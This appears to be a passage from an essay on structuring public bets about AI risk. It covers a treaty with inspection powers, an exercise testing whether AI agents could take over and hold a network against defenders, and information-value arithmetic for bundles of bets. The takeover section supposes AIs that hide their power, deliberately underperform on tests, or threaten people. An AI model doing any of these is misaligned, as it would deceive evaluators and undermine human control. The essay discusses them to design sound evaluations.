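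> The optimists win if at least 100 countries, including the United States and China, have adopted a single written text by 23 November 2027. The text must give a named body, independent of AI companies, the power to inspect the most capable AI systems, but it need not be in force. Official UN records determine which countries have adopted it.

Without the inspection conditions, the optimists could win with a declaration that commits nobody to anything. The draft includes China because China is one of the main developers of advanced AI. According to Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that the US should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

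The pessimists could win despite being wrong if countries agreed on a strong text in December 2027, or if the US and China made an effective deal outside the UN. To reduce the first risk, the bettors could divide the stakes among three events: countries adopt any text by the deadline, the US and China both join one with inspection powers by the end of 2028, and inspectors examine a system by the end of 2029. A bet of a few thousand dollars would not lead governments to change a treaty, but a diplomat who had placed one might influence whether a weak text included the word "inspect", so officials involved in the talks should not take part. A campaigner for a treaty might also bet against it as a hedge.

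This draft has the clearest criterion of the four but possibly the most confusing implications. Alexander explains that conditional forecasts don't reveal what causes what. For example, an election victory for the Democrats might go with a bad economy because the bad economy helped them win. Similarly, countries may adopt a strict treaty because AI has just caused a disaster. These invented figures describe someone who thinks a treaty would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe in every case:

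| | Chance of a treaty | Risk with a treaty | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious AI accident (10% likely) | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| No serious accident (90% likely) | 2% | 20% | 28% |

The overall chance of a treaty is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%, and about two thirds of that comes from cases with an accident. This person would estimate the risk at 34% if they learned only that countries had adopted a treaty, and at 29% if they learned only that countries had not. They could therefore welcome the treaty and still become more worried on hearing about it. Both sides should publish separate updates for a treaty that follows an accident and one that doesn't, or observers will misread the result.

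### The ability to overpower humanity

*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance that, unless companies slow down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He and a sceptic who put the chance at 5% could easily agree on odds, but they would have no safe way to find out who was right. A complete test would let an AI try to overthrow the government. People might be unable to stop it if it succeeded, and a failure wouldn't prove that it lacked the power, because it might have chosen to wait. A test in an isolated network is safer, but it leaves out the real people the AI would have to persuade, pay or threaten.

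Smaller tests, such as those for autonomous replication, can still provide evidence about parts of the problem. Teams of people could also play an AI with limited resources in a simulated crisis, to see whether governments notice and respond. An exercise against professional defenders would be one of the more direct options:

> The overpowering side wins if, by 31 December 2028, AI agents take control of an isolated copy of a large organisation's network and keep control for 30 days against a professional security team, in at least three of five attempts. The team may disconnect any machine. An outside evaluator chooses the team and publishes the result, but may keep the methods secret.

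If the agents won, the sceptic could reasonably reply that an organisation's network is much smaller than a country and that real defenders could call for help. If they lost, the pessimist could reply that the agents had too little computing power or were deliberately underperforming. The objection about computing power is serious, because Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power on their AIs as the public can. The terms should therefore specify how much computing power the agents get. The developer should not choose the model version, because it could submit a weak one to avoid regulation or a strong one to win a security contract. The evaluator should also choose the defenders, since a security firm might want to exaggerate the threat.

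Combining results from partial tests is difficult. If a takeover required five independent abilities and an AI had a 90% chance of succeeding at each, it would have a 59% chance of succeeding at all five. But the AI might find another route that needed only two of them, or the defenders might learn from its first attempt. Before the exercise, a sceptic who believes that people can always switch an AI off should say how long defenders would have to lose control for the sceptic to doubt that. The pessimist should say which failure by the AI would be reassuring. Even with these commitments, the exercise would not directly test whether AI could overpower humanity.

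### One bet or a bundle

The percentage of maximum value of information (POM VOI) can show which of these drafts is worth the effort. A hypothetical pessimist puts the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 30%. The pessimist sees a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and would raise the risk estimate to 45% if one happened and lower it to 15% if not. These numbers are consistent, since 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 15% = 30%.

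- If yes, KL = 0.45 log₂(0.45 / 0.30) + 0.55 log₂(0.55 / 0.70) = 0.072 bits.
- If no, KL = 0.15 log₂(0.15 / 0.30) + 0.85 log₂(0.85 / 0.70) = 0.088 bits.
- VOI = 0.5 × 0.072 + 0.5 × 0.088 = 0.080 bits.
- The entropy at 30% is 0.881 bits.
- POM VOI = 0.080 / 0.881 = 9.1%.

Now add the bet on dangerous goals. The same pessimist gives a "yes" on that bet a 40% chance, and thinks it more likely if there is an explosion:

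| Explosion | Evaluators find dangerous goals | Chance | New estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30% | 55% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 30% |
| No | Yes | 10% | 25% |
| No | No | 40% | 12.5% |

On its own, the bet on dangerous goals has a POM VOI of 7.9%. The two bets' separate values add up to 17%, but the same calculation over the four rows gives only 12.3% because the events tend to happen together. The second bet is still useful because it distinguishes an explosion that leaves the pessimist at 30% from one that raises the pessimist's estimate to 55%. A single bet on speed would not do this, and a second bet on speed might have added almost nothing.

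The AI Futures Project, which published Kokotajlo's scenario, has run into this problem. Its *AI 2027*, a page of reactions to the scenario, lists bets the project made with critics. In one, each side stakes $100 on whether AI will reach the project's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with Guillermo Rauch as judge. But the project complained that most of the bets people offered depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. Someone who took ten such bets would risk ten times as much money but learn hardly any more than from one.

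The project's bet with Jan Kulveit combines many forecasts in another way. A panel will judge whether the scenario has proved as accurate as an older one by Kokotajlo. The project receives $800 if it has, and Kulveit receives $100 if it hasn't, which implies an 11% chance that the project wins. The possible panellists include several people and the top three AIs at the time. This avoids arguments about individual milestones, but a reader who learns only the verdict won't know which forecasts failed. AIs would also be awkward judges of a bet on whether AIs have dangerous goals.

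Combining milestones under one threshold has a similar drawback. Barnett and Besiroglu could lose their bet once any two of seven milestones were met, so the easiest two mattered most. According to Manifold, Barnett also realised that they might avoid losing if people stopped publishing results on the benchmarks. A small separate bet on each milestone would have recorded more information, and a benchmark that fell out of use would have affected only its own bet.

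A Metaculus series based on McCaslin and colleagues' work goes further and includes the updates in the forecast. It contains their main question about extinction and four informative nearer-term questions, and it pairs each of the four with the main question so readers can see how much the forecasters expect each answer to matter. Bettors could publish their own updates in the same form, but they should be careful about leaving this to AI forecasters. Alexander says these now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI about a year earlier, it did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

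A bundle also reduces the role of luck if its bets are different enough. If the better forecaster has a 60% chance of winning each of five equal and independent bets at even odds, they have a 68% chance of winning at least three. If all five depend on the same event, the chance stays at 60%. The four drafts and the acceleration test make five bets, but they are far from independent. AI companies control much of the evidence for all of them except the one on a global framework. If the companies stopped admitting outside evaluators, the bettors might be able to settle only that one, using the UN's records.
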